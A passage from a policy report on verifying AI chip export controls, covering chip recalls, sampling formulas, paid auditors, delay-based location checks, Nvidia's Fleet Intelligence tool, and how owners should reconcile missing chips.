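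Video walkthroughs suit sites where the owner cannot install fixed cameras, and they let a remote auditor look inside the servers. But an employee holds the camera and controls what it leaves out, and the auditor cannot examine anything odd in person.

### Calling chips in

BIS could have owners send some of their chips to an American office instead of inspecting them on site. No country appears to use this method for export controls yet. In CNAS's 2023 proposal, BIS would draw serial numbers at random from a chip registry every two weeks. Avellar and Grunewald would give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship the chosen chips to the nearest US embassy, consulate or Commercial Service office, using an established carrier such as DHL or FedEx.

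Staff at the office would read each chip's identity, look for tampering and use the shipping receipt to check that the package came from the expected place. They would return each chip within a day or two. If another company held the chips, the owner would have to arrange the shipment with that company. BIS could respond to a missing or altered chip by investigating the current and previous owners, visiting the site or temporarily barring the owner from buying more chips.

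A recall shows only that the owner could get hold of the chip quickly, not that it was in the right rack. CNAS assumes that smugglers could not bring a chip back from China in time, or that BIS would probably notice if they did. That assumption is questionable in Southeast Asia. A flight from southern China to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours, so someone could carry a chip back by hand and post it from a Malaysian address.

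Recalls are likely to work better against brokers than against companies that smuggle chips for their own use, unless BIS sets a very short deadline or recalls many chips at once. A broker who has sold a chip to a stranger in Shenzhen will struggle to borrow it back, while a Chinese company that set up the Malaysian buyer itself can take the chip out of its own server.

Offices would also need to guard against replicas and swapped serial numbers. CNAS budgeted $10,000 for a high-resolution camera and a plug-in scanner to read the chips' identities. Avellar and Grunewald point out that staff would need training and secure storage for the chips. They suggest starting in a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

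### Why notice matters

An owner that has sold 200 chips and knows when inspectors are coming can borrow 200 from another company for the day, or copy the missing chips' serial numbers onto other hardware. Two linked companies inspected in different weeks can show the same chips twice. Inspectors could expose this by checking the chips' keys, but not by just counting the chips.

The June amendment from the U.S. House of Representatives would not necessarily prevent such tricks, since its periodic audits could take place on the same date every year. Britain already announces some inspections in advance. According to *Compliance visits explained*, a government guide for holders of export licences, inspectors agree a date with the company well ahead of the visit and send it a questionnaire to complete first. This is a reasonable way to find bookkeeping mistakes at honest companies, but a poor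 way to catch smugglers.

Predictable dates also help short-lived front companies. If inspectors visited every data centre on the anniversary of its first delivery, they would never visit a company that received chips in January, sold them in February and dissolved in July. If BIS instead gave each data centre a one-in-twelve chance of a visit every month, it would make the same number of visits on average, but would have about a 41 per cent chance of visiting the company in its first six months.

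Surprise visits abroad are harder to arrange, since US officials usually need the host government's cooperation. BIS could ask owners to agree to these visits in advance as a licence condition. A recall avoids much of the problem because officials inspect the chip at the embassy instead of travelling to it.

### How many chips to check

BIS can find out whether smuggling is happening on a large scale by checking a random sample of chips. CNAS asked how many chips BIS would have to sample to have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one diverted chip if 10,000 were missing.

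Let S be the stock of exported chips, N the number of diverted ones, p the desired confidence and n the number of draws. One draw picks a diverted chip with probability N/S, and misses with probability 1 − N/S. All n draws miss with probability:

(1 − N/S)^n

For BIS to have a probability p of at least one hit, this must equal 1 − p. Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing gives:

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S)

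If 10,000 of 1 million chips have been diverted, the formula gives a sample size of ln(0.1) / ln(0.99), or about 229. If the stock is 10 million chips, with the same 10,000 diverted, each draw is a tenth as likely to pick a diverted chip, and the sample size rises to about 2,300.

This assumes that an inspector who draws a diverted chip always notices the diversion. If the owner can pass off a substitute half the time, the chance that a draw reveals a diversion falls to N/(2S), and BIS needs about twice as many draws.

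| Exported stock | Draws if inspectors catch every diverted chip they draw | Draws if they catch half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 229 | 460 |
| 6 million | 1,380 | 2,760 |
| 10 million | 2,300 | 4,600 |

These figures are for one period, which CNAS set at six months. BIS would therefore have to make twice as many draws in a year, or roughly one for every 2,000 chips in the stock if inspectors always notice that a chip is missing.

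The middle row is the best estimate for the present, but it is based on a projection because no count newer than CNAS's 1 million for October 2023 seems to be public. If the stock has grown at a constant rate towards the 70 million that CNAS planned for by the end of the decade, it is now a little over 6 million. The true number could easily be several million higher or lower, which is another reason to have a registry.

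### What the formula leaves out

For smuggling on the scale that Epoch AI estimates, an incomplete list is a much bigger problem than a small sample, because BIS can only draw chips on its list. If all 466,000 chips in Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling through 2025 were part of a listed stock of 6 million, BIS would need 29 draws for a 90 per cent chance of finding one. If nobody registered the smuggled chips, BIS may never find any of them this way.

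The list also has to be accurate. If 10,000 chips out of 1 million are missing, a random sample of 229 will include about 2.3 of them on average. But if another 1 per cent of the entries are wrong because of typing errors and unrecorded repairs, the sample will also include about 2.3 of those. BIS would have to investigate both, and an owner could blame missing chips on bookkeeping errors.

Doubling the sample helps when inspectors sometimes overlook a fake, because each extra chip gives them another chance to spot one, but it does not help when the fakes are good enough to fool every inspector. If there is a 50 per cent chance that a smuggler's replicas are that good, BIS has at most a 50 per cent chance of catching the smuggler, however many chips it checks. BIS would do better to spend some of the money for extra inspections on a more reliable test.

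The formula also gives the chance of catching at least one smuggler rather than a particular one. Suppose 20 front companies have each diverted 500 chips from a stock of 6 million. With 1,380 draws, BIS has a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of those 10,000 chips, but each company has an 89 per cent chance of escaping. Any company BIS finds may lead it to others that share an owner or a supplier.

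CNAS's calculation assumes that all chips are equally risky, but it suggests that BIS could check trusted cloud companies' chips less often. If BIS knew that all 10,000 diverted chips were among 1 million sold to unfamiliar buyers, it could sample 229 chips from that group instead of 1,380 from the whole stock. BIS should still sample some chips from the trusted companies, or smugglers would learn to buy from their employees.

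### Auditors whom the owners pay

BIS does not have enough staff for thousands of visits a year, so Grunewald proposes that importers of certain goods hire private auditors. BIS would accredit the auditors, approve their plans and penalise those that did not carry them out. Accounting firms, inspection companies such as SGS and new specialist firms could apply for accreditation. BIS could require an audit as a condition of a licence, or exempt buyers who hired an auditor from needing a licence.

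The proposal estimates that 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months, as long as auditors visited larger sites more often. This is far fewer checks than sampling individual chips would seem to need, because each inspection covers a whole site. The figure fits sites of about 7,000 chips, with each site visited about three times in six months. If the million chips were in sites of 500, the chance would fall to about 19 per cent. Auditors would also need to count carefully enough to notice a single missing chip.

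The audits would cost about $2.5 million a year per million chips, or around $3,000 per visit. For 6 million chips, owners would pay $15 million a year, about 0.005 per cent of the price of the hardware by the proposal's estimate.

An auditor who reports missing chips may lose a customer. A dishonest owner would look for an auditor known for finding nothing wrong, and auditors competing for business might be tempted to build that reputation. BIS could punish auditors for departing from their plans, but an auditor could follow the plan without looking very hard.

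Australia has a similar arrangement for food exports. According to the Australian Government's *Approval as an Export Auditor*, exporters hire approved auditors, who report to the government and must show that they have no conflict of interest, such as being an exporter's employee. The Australian Department of Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry keeps checking the auditors after it approves them. But only the department's own employees may audit plants that prepare or store meat for the United States, according to its *Approved auditor information*.

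An owner's fee can influence auditors even if they are banned from working for the owner. BIS could reduce this conflict of interest by assigning auditors to owners at random and paying them from a fund to which all owners contribute. It could also repeat some visits without warning. At 70 visits a month per million chips, auditors would make about 5,000 visits a year for a stock of 6 million chips. Repeating 5 per cent of these would add about 250 visits a year, about a sixth as many as the end-use checks BIS makes now.

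### What recalls would cost

In 2023, CNAS estimated that a full programme of recalls would cost about $10.9 million a year for 500 chips and $11.8 million for 5,000. The totals are close because most of the costs would be fixed. CNAS assumed three employees at a central office and one at each of 30 offices abroad, at $300,000 each, totalling $9.9 million. A reserve of 100 chips to lend to owners would add $800,000 a year, and each recall would add only $200. On these assumptions, 3,000 recalls a year, about the number needed for a stock of 6 million chips, would cost $11.4 million. Wages and chip prices have changed since then, so these figures are only a rough guide.

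The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) gives a more recent but much narrower estimate. It estimates that the version of the Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved would require ten more BIS employees to write rules, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports, at a total cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. The estimate does not mention employees to inspect chips, so the office seems to assume that others would do most of the checking.

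Recalls would also burden owners, who would have to take working chips out of their servers. CNAS argued that owners would hardly notice, because data centres already replace broken chips 10 to 100 times as often as BIS would recall working ones. This estimate was partly based on CNAS's guess that about 5 per cent of chips fail each year.

A measured replacement rate is much lower, at about 0.45 per cent a year. In *Story of Two GPUs*, Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025) studied Delta, a University of Illinois system with 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips. Its operators replaced four of 448 A100s in 895 days and two of 608 H100s in 146 days, a total of six replacements in 11.7 million hours of chip operation.

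With only six replacements, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1 per cent. The count also leaves out the testing period before Delta opened, when errors were about ten times as frequent and staff replaced some hardware. Delta's chips were busy only about half the time, so chips in a commercial data centre might wear out faster. Still, a true rate of 5 per cent for a system like Delta now looks very unlikely.

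At an annual replacement rate of 0.45 per cent, an owner of 4,600 chips would replace about 21 a year instead of the 230 that CNAS's guess implies. This makes false repair claims easier to spot, because an owner that reports 200 broken chips a year will stand out. Recalls would also add more to normal maintenance than CNAS expected, about one for every nine replacements.

Some chips are also awkward to send. Delta's H100s share a module with a central processor, so the operators would probably have to remove both. Removing one chip can also stop the others in the same server. But an owner of 5,000 chips would receive only two or three requests a year. If each request took an eight-chip server offline for two days, the owner would lose about 40 of its 1.8 million chip-days a year.

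## Checking location remotely by timing a chip's replies

In delay-based location verification, also known as ping-based verification, a computer sends a chip a message and times the reply. Because signals take time to travel, a chip that replies quickly must be fairly close. The computer can be hundreds of kilometres away and can check the chips in a data centre every day, whereas inspectors may visit a few times a year.

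No US rule today requires owners to check a chip's location by timing its replies. The Chip Security Act would accept this as one of several methods, and Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that some of its foreign customers will have to use its own version.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that GPS is unsuitable for locating chips inside a data centre because satellite signals are too weak to get through the walls.

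### How the check works

The check has to establish which chip replied and how far away it could be. A chip proves its identity by device attestation, using the secret key inside it. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, measures the time:

1. The landmark server sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns the signature.
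3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature against the public key in the ownership record.
4. The server calculates the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The server uses a new number every time, so a valid signature shows that the chip has only just replied. The calculation is:

maximum distance = signal speed × (round-trip time − processing time) ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second, or two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. If the whole exchange takes 12 milliseconds and the chip spends 2 of them signing the number, 10 milliseconds are left for travel. The server divides by two because the signal travels there and back, so the chip is within 200,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km of the server.

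If the server subtracts too much processing time, the calculated distance will be too small, and the server may clear a chip that is in China. It should subtract only the shortest time the chip could need, or nothing. Without subtracting the 2 milliseconds in the example, the limit would be 1,200 km, which is less precise but still correct.

### What a landmark in Singapore can rule out

The table shows what a server in Singapore could conclude about five cities from the travel time alone.

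| Travel time there and back | Maximum distance | Cities where the chip could be | Cities ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 100 km | Johor Bahru | Kuala Lumpur, Jakarta, Bangkok, Shenzhen |
| 4 milliseconds | 400 km | Johor Bahru, Kuala Lumpur | Jakarta, Bangkok, Shenzhen |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | Johor Bahru, Kuala Lumpur, Jakarta | Bangkok, Shenzhen |
| 15 milliseconds | 1,500 km | All except Shenzhen | Shenzhen |
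| 30 milliseconds | 3,000 km | All five | None |

The island of Hainan, the nearest part of China likely to have a large data centre, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore. A travel time below about 19 milliseconds therefore rules out both Hainan and the Chinese mainland.

Replies take longer than the straight-line distance implies, because cables bend and network equipment adds delays. A chip in Kuala Lumpur could in theory reply to a server in Singapore in just over 3 milliseconds but might take 8. An 8-millisecond reply would show only that the chip was within 800 km of the server. That is enough to rule out China but not Sumatra, much of which is also within 800 km.

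A slow reply does not by itself prove where a chip is. A chip that takes 30 milliseconds to reply may be in Shenzhen, or it may be in Johor Bahru on a busy network that sends its traffic through another country. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) calls round-trip time "one-sided evidence" because many things can delay a signal but nothing can make it travel faster than light.

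The server should send several challenges and keep the fastest reply. If nine replies take 30 milliseconds and the tenth takes 9 milliseconds, the chip is within 900 km of the server. If every reply is slow for weeks, the owner should have to explain why. AI Frontiers reports that an unusually wide range of possible locations could be a warning sign for regulators.

### Where to put the landmarks

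The method locates a chip more precisely when landmarks are nearby. In tests reported in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, it located a B200, one of Nvidia's newer chips, to within 79 km in an area with many landmarks. It located an older V100 only to within 298 km because the nearest reliable landmark was further away.

CSET estimates that the method can locate a chip to within about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). This is accurate enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two neighbouring data centres it is in. It may not show which side of the narrow strait between Singapore and Johor Bahru a chip is on.

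Ruling out China is harder for chips in countries that border it. Hanoi is about 130 km from the border, so a landmark there would have to receive a reply within 1.3 milliseconds to show that a chip is not in China. Many chips that are legitimately elsewhere in northern Vietnam could not reply that fast, however good their connection. BIS would have to put landmarks very close to the data centres or rely on inspections.

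Unexplained delays also make the result less precise. *5G CATS* (2026) points out that each extra millisecond of delay a server tolerates adds about 100 km to the chip's possible distance. It proposes checking chips over a type of 5G mobile connection designed to keep delays short and predictable. In simulations, this cut the variation in reply times to 2.6 milliseconds, which still corresponds to about 260 km.

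### What the owner would have to do

Avellar and Grunewald suggest that chip makers write the firmware and set up the landmark servers, and that BIS periodically ask exporters or end users to start a check. An owner would have four main tasks.

The owner first enrols each chip by installing the firmware and giving the landmark operator the chip's public key, serial number and site. It is best to do this during a physical count, so that someone can confirm that the key belongs to a chip in the rack. Reply times from the first few weeks then provide a baseline. If a chip in Johor usually replies in 3 milliseconds and begins to take 12, it could still be in Johor, but the owner should find out whether the network has changed.

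An owner that leases out its chips may not control the machines. In the earlier example of a Singapore finance company that leases 2,000 chips to a Malaysian cloud company, only the cloud company could install the firmware. The finance company would need a lease clause requiring the cloud company to install it and keep it running.

The second task is to let the checks through the network. Data centres usually block unknown traffic from the internet, but the owner can make a narrow exception for messages between its servers and the landmarks. If the servers open each connection, nobody outside needs a way to start one, and the landmark can still send the challenge and time the reply.

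Some secure data centres have no outside connection. Trade associations have cited these sites to argue that companies could not comply with the Act. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defence of the bill, says in response that such sites could use audits or attestations by trusted companies instead.

The third task is to choose how often to run the checks. Monthly checks could leave a chip unobserved for four weeks, while hourly checks would produce many false alarms. Suppose an owner has 5,000 chips and sets a time limit that 99.9 per cent of replies from correctly located chips meet. If it sends each chip one challenge an hour, it will make 120,000 checks a day and get about 120 false alarms. Sending each chip one challenge a day would reduce that to about five a day.

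A better approach would be to check each chip daily at an unpredictable time and count the check as failed only if several replies over an hour or two are all too slow. This would remove most false alarms, though a long network fault could still cause them across a whole building.

The fourth task is to keep the results. For each check, the record should show the chip, the landmark, the random number, the signed reply, the times and the calculated distance. The landmark operator should sign this record so that the owner cannot change it later. Owners should also keep records of failed checks, because 200 failures in one hall on the same afternoon may mean something different from 200 scattered over a year. No rule sets how long to keep these results, but the five years that apply to export records would be sensible.

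### What the check cannot see

A chip can reply only when it is running and connected, so the check cannot locate chips on a ship, in a warehouse or in a server that is switched off. If a broker in Bangkok receives 500 chips and sends them straight on to China, the landmarks will receive no replies from them.

Nor is silence proof of smuggling, so the owner needs separate rules for deciding when to call a silent chip missing.

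The check also doesn't show who is using the chip. A critic writing for Tech Policy Press argues that a processor in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China, and its location would be the same in either case. This is correct, but it is mainly a reason to keep customer records as well. BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access covers such customers, while timing a chip's replies is meant to detect chips that have physically left.

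CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) warns that commercial chip security is not usually designed to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access, so a determined smuggler might fool the location check. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the Act, replies that imperfect checks would still deter smugglers, especially at large sites, where they would have to falsify the locations of thousands of chips.

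This argument convincingly shows that location checks would make smuggling harder and more expensive. A smuggler who now needs only a shell company and a freight forwarder would also need technical skill and a long-running operation. But BIS should not rule out inspecting a site just because its chips pass the check, particularly if the owner is new and has bought many chips.

### Prototypes and Nvidia's software

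The method already works on a small scale, in what Avellar and Grunewald call a "rudimentary" version that researchers built for Nvidia's H100 chips. According to Transformer, it used servers from Google's Cloud Run service as landmarks, which suggests that operators could rent existing computers instead of building a new network.

Nvidia has since developed its own software. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reported in December that the company had privately demonstrated an optional update that could show which country a chip was in. The update used the chips' confidential computing features, which protect data during processing and can prove a chip's identity. Nvidia announced the software that month as Fleet Intelligence, a tool for customers to monitor their chips across data centres.

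Fleet Intelligence is meant to verify the identity and location of Nvidia's products for BIS audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it uses communication delays and other data from the servers.

The software was optional until 30 November, when Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" based outside the United States, which are companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use it. The software is free (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The requirement is Nvidia's own commercial condition, so an owner that ignored it might lose access to new chips but would not break an export rule merely by doing so.

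Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips. That is a much larger trial than the H100 prototype, but even if all 100,000 chips are abroad, they would be less than 2 per cent of the roughly 6 million exported chips that CNAS's old projection implies.

Voltgrid News lists several things Nvidia has not disclosed:

- when the requirement begins;
- which models it covers;
- what happens to a company that refuses;
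- whether BIS will receive data outside an audit.

Older chips may be a serious gap in this method. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia supports the necessary attestation only on its two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Many of the chips that smugglers have already moved are H100s, and the H200s that BIS may license for China are from the same older generation. The H100 prototype suggests that some form of check is possible on these chips, but Nvidia does not appear to have offered one to customers.

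The requirement also depends on who counts as a neocloud. It might not cover a shell company that claims to buy chips for its own research, or a reseller that never installs them. BIS could write a broader rule covering all buyers above a certain size, whatever their stated plans for the chips.

Nvidia also runs the servers that time the replies, according to Avellar and Grunewald. The company that sold the chips therefore controls the evidence of where they went. CSET's proposal to have a BIS-certified third party operate the landmarks would reduce that conflict of interest.

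### What it would cost

The cost estimates come mainly from a paper by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, who put the cost of developing the firmware at under $1 million. A worldwide network would need 100 to 500 landmarks, each costing about $25,000 a year, for a total of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the summary of that paper, gives a much lower figure of less than $1 million to set up and maintain a system for several years. That would pay for only a small network. At the same rate, ten landmarks would cost $250,000 a year. Ten might be enough for a trial in Malaysia and Singapore, but not for worldwide coverage.

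For a stock of 6 million chips, even the largest landmark network would cost about $2 per chip a year. The private audits that Grunewald and Aarne proposed in March 2026 would cost slightly more, at about $15 million a year for the same stock. However, the landmark figures exclude the owner's work on enrolment and network settings, and the cost of investigating chips that fail a check. These costs could easily exceed the cost of the servers if false alarms were common.

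Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner (2026), in an interview in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that CSET's researchers had simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions to estimate what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. In every scenario, timed signals found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections.

The number of scenarios matters less than whether their assumptions cover real-world conditions. Nobody has yet measured how many smuggled chips a working system detects. The result is still plausible because a server can check a thousand more chips at almost no extra cost, while inspectors have to travel to each new site.

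CSET also judged methods by whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only timed signals and physical inspections met all four criteria. Video inspections and mail-in checks did not meet the security criterion. CSET's rating of mail-in checks conflicts with that of Avellar and Grunewald, who rate short-notice recalls as highly effective. CSET recommends physical inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up suspicious results.

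### Whether the industry can do it

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed the Act in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America. In July 2025, the association and other industry groups had asked Congress to fully review technical feasibility and standards before passing the law.

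Nvidia itself has been less negative about the technology. By May 2025 it had acknowledged that a system for sending limited data, including a chip's location, would be "technically feasible" to develop, according to AI Frontiers. But it did not endorse the Act, and for a long time it played down AI chip diversion, the problem the Act was meant to solve. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of such diversion.

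Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor of the Act, says that Nvidia was more confident in private. Foster, a former physicist who has designed computer chips, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that when he raised technical safeguards with the company's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Chip Tracking* (2026), which recounts the interview, notes that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the conversation.

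Foster has an interest in making his bill look practical, so his account alone would be weak evidence. It became more believable when Nvidia announced, less than three weeks after the interview, that it would require location checks for some foreign customers.

Nvidia's public position on smuggling has also changed. In October 2026, it called the diversion of its products "insignificant" and would not say directly whether Fleet Intelligence could prevent it. On 3 December, Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia had deployed the tool to help detect and prevent smuggling, but that no company could stop smuggling alone (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). At the same hearing, he conceded that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

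The industry's objection is now strongest on scale. Nvidia sells software that uses chips' signed replies to timed messages, so it is hard to argue that chips cannot send them. But the company has not published how often the software gives a false alarm, how accurately it locates chips in different countries, or whether it has ever found a smuggled chip. Outsiders therefore cannot yet judge the tests, although it would be too strong to call the method "untested".

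CAIS Action Fund complains of a "Catch-22" in which the industry opposes widespread use of location checks and then cites the lack of it as a reason for delay. BIS could address this by starting with new chips in Malaysia and Singapore, publishing the error rates after six months, and extending the requirement if the rates were acceptable. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate that companies could introduce the necessary features in as little as six months. A major change to chip design would take two or three years, but the June amendment does not direct Commerce to require one.

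### Fears of a back door

When Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025, they alleged that the company had mature technology to track its chips and disable them remotely. They attributed the claim to unnamed American AI experts and also mentioned US lawmakers' call for tracking, according to Fortune (2025).

In its denial, Nvidia said there was "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor". Within days, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, confirmed that US officials were discussing software or physical changes to chips for better location tracking (Taipei Times, 2025). Kratsios was describing a published policy, but foreign buyers might reasonably find the two statements hard to reconcile.

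CAIS Action Fund replies that a chip's owner would know about the location-checking software and control it. The software would run separately from the chip's calculations, could not read a customer's work, and would output only an approximate location. Data centres already monitor each chip's power use and temperature, which can reveal more about the customer's work than its location does.

These are good answers to the charge that timing a reply is itself a back door. But any new firmware can contain mistakes, and a mistake in code that handles outside messages could let an intruder in. Nvidia could reduce this risk by letting independent experts examine the code and by keeping the location software separate from the parts of the chip that process customers' data.

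Some of the group's other assurances go further than the June amendment. The group claims the Act forbids kill switches, but the amendment only says that it does not direct Commerce to require them. The group also says location data would stay with companies unless they found a problem, but the amendment would let Commerce keep a central record of chips that includes their locations.

The fear that tracking could lead to remote control also has some basis. In 2025, Reuters reported that Foster wanted rules to track chips and to stop unlicensed ones from starting up. He now plans to introduce a bill next year that would require a valid licence before an advanced chip could connect. *5G CATS* describes a similar mechanism, in which a chip that misses a location check stops computing until it passes one. The paper proposes this pause as an improvement on permanently erasing the chip's key, which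 would disable an honest chip after a single failed check.

To reassure foreign buyers, a government could by law require chips to report their approximate location but forbid anyone to use the result to switch a chip off automatically. BIS would then have to investigate a failed check, which is slower than an automatic shutoff but much less dangerous for an honest owner with a bad network connection.

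Designers could also limit what the check reveals. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a system in which the chip times its own messages to a landmark, possibly without identifying itself. The chip could then issue a signed statement that it is in an allowed area without revealing the distance. BIS would need to be able to trust the chip's calculation, and the paper argues that stronger physical protection of the key would make the result more trustworthy.

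For most owners, the ordinary version of the timing check would reveal little that BIS did not already know, because ownership records give each chip's exact address and a landmark gives only a circle that should contain it. Software that collects other data at the same time poses the greater risk to confidentiality. An owner worried about this could ask for a tool that only signs and returns the random number and sends Nvidia no other data about its servers.

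## Deciding when chips count as missing

Reconciliation means comparing the chips in an owner's records with those found in a check. The cloud company in the earlier example had 4,600 chips on its books at the end of the month. If its month-end check finds only 4,536, the company has to work out whether the other 64, enough to fill eight servers of eight chips each, are gone or just hard to find.

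No general US rule sets out how owners should decide when chips count as missing. The June 2026 US House amendment would leave BIS to decide how long owners may investigate and whether to set a minimum number of chips.

### Matching the record to the racks

The company should compare serial numbers as well as totals, to identify both the chips that are in the ledger but not in the racks and those that are in the racks but not in the ledger. A gap of 64 could mean that 70 listed chips are absent and six unlisted ones are present. Suppose here that there are no unlisted chips, so exactly 64 are absent.

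The record and the count must also refer to the same moment, or a server moved between halls during the count may appear twice or not at all. To avoid this, the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* has nuclear sites list what they hold at midnight on the day of the count and treat that day's deliveries and shipments as having happened before the count.

### Why the books should balance exactly

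The IAEA checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares a chip registry to this kind of accounting. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA calculates "material unaccounted for" as:

(opening stock + increases − decreases) − stock found

For the cloud company, this is (4,096 + 1,044 − 540) − 4,536 = 64.

The result means different things for different materials. Plants have to weigh and sample bulk material such as uranium powder, and their measurements are never perfect. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1 per cent when a plutonium reprocessing plant balances its books. A plant that handles 800 kg could easily be out by 8 kg, which the IAEA considers enough for a possible bomb, even if nobody has stolen anything. Fuel assemblies are items that inspectors can identify and count, so the difference should be zero,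 and the IAEA wants any other result investigated.

AI chips are also countable items, so imprecise measurement cannot explain the company's gap of 64. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, considers any difference at a site with only countable items a serious problem, because either an item is lost, diverted or misplaced, or the bookkeeping is inadequate. But a gap does not prove a crime. In the IAEA handbook, a gap is an estimate of how much someone could have diverted, not a sign that anyone did.

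The comparison works better for physical counts than for remote checks, which can miss chips that are still in their racks.

### Ruling out innocent explanations

The company should immediately save its door logs and camera footage, which its systems may otherwise overwrite. It can then work through the possible explanations, starting with the easiest to check.

The company first checks recent moves. If eight servers left Johor for Penang on the last day of the month, for example, neither site would have counted them. The company can check its ledger for departures with no matching arrival. The IAEA does the same with nuclear shipments and sends countries the results twice a year. A freight receipt shows only that some boxes left, so staff in Penang should scan the chips before the company closes the case.

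Repairs are another common reason for chips to be absent. Chips seldom need replacing, but a server may go back to its builder with eight working chips inside because another part has failed. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM reported hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month, with many failures needing repair by the supplier. If that rate applies to servers, a company with 575 of them would have 12 to 29 failures a month, and having eight servers away at once would not be unusual. A receipt from the workshop listing the serial numbers would show where the chips are.

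If staff say they scrapped the chips, the company needs a certificate of destruction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, suggests that governments buy broken AI chips and certify their destruction, so that nobody can repair them and use them at an unmonitored site.

Next, someone who did not do the original count should repeat it. Typing errors tend to be scattered, and often produce a serial number that nobody can find and a similar one that nobody recognises. If eight whole servers seem to be missing, it is more likely that someone skipped a row of racks or entered a delivery twice. Any correction to the ledger should identify the entry it corrects, as the IAEA requires for nuclear records.

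If the company did part of the check remotely, it should also look for network faults. It can see whether other equipment on the same switch or power supply has stopped responding, and then send someone to inspect the racks.

That leaves loss, theft and unauthorized sale. The company should compare the door logs with its repair and delivery records and find out who had access to the servers. Someone from outside the site should lead this work, because the site manager may have stolen the chips. The chips should count as missing whatever the cause, even if the company never learns it.

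### Telling a fault from a theft

Few chips fail permanently. At the rate measured on the University of Illinois's Delta system, 0.45 per cent a year, an owner of 4,600 chips would replace about 0.4 a week. If these failures were independent, three or more would occur in less than 1 per cent of weeks. Sixty-four independent failures in a week would be practically impossible, so if that many chips stopped responding, there must be a common cause. It could be theft, but it could also be a power cut, a broken network switch or a site move.

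Temporary faults are much more common. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips would have a failure roughly every 30 minutes. At that rate, 4,600 chips would have about 15 failures a week.

*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) estimated that Delta's servers were available 99.5 per cent of the time. The estimate is rough, partly because it treats every chip error as an interruption. If the cloud company's servers had the same availability, about three of its 575 servers would be down at any moment. About one check in a hundred would find eight or more down by chance alone, so if the company checked daily, this would happen three or four times a year.

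Most of these servers soon come back online. On Delta, taking a server out of service and restarting it took up to 48 hours, but much less on average. If the same eight servers are still not responding after three days, someone should inspect them in person. They may be broken rather than missing. In one case on Delta, a memory error lasted 17 days because no monitoring system prompted anyone to reset the chip.

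Delta also had eight system-wide outages in 855 days. The causes included network problems, maintenance and a tornado, but none was a chip failure. A thief could take advantage of such an outage, since nobody expects chips to respond during one. The company should therefore repeat its check afterwards. If all 4,600 chips stop responding in an outage on Friday and only 4,536 respond once it ends on Monday, the outage no longer explains why the other 64 aren't responding.

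| What the company sees | Likely explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| One chip is silent but the other seven in its server reply | The chip is faulty | Have a technician examine it |
| Eight neighbouring servers and their network switch go silent together | The switch or power supply has failed | Repair it and repeat the check |
| Eight servers go silent on the day of a planned move | Staff have not yet reconnected them | Scan them at the new site |
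| Eight servers in different halls go silent on different nights and stay silent | Theft is a serious possibility | Count the servers and study the door logs |

False alarms may be especially common when owners first start checking. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024), a study of two clusters at Meta, found that the failure rate on one varied from about 2.5 to 17.5 per 1,000 server-days. For 575 servers, that would be between one and ten failures a day. The rate also appeared to rise when operators added new health checks, because these detected faults that had probably existed before. BIS should therefore be careful not to mistake failed location checks in the first months for widespread smuggling.

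### How long chips should be unexplained

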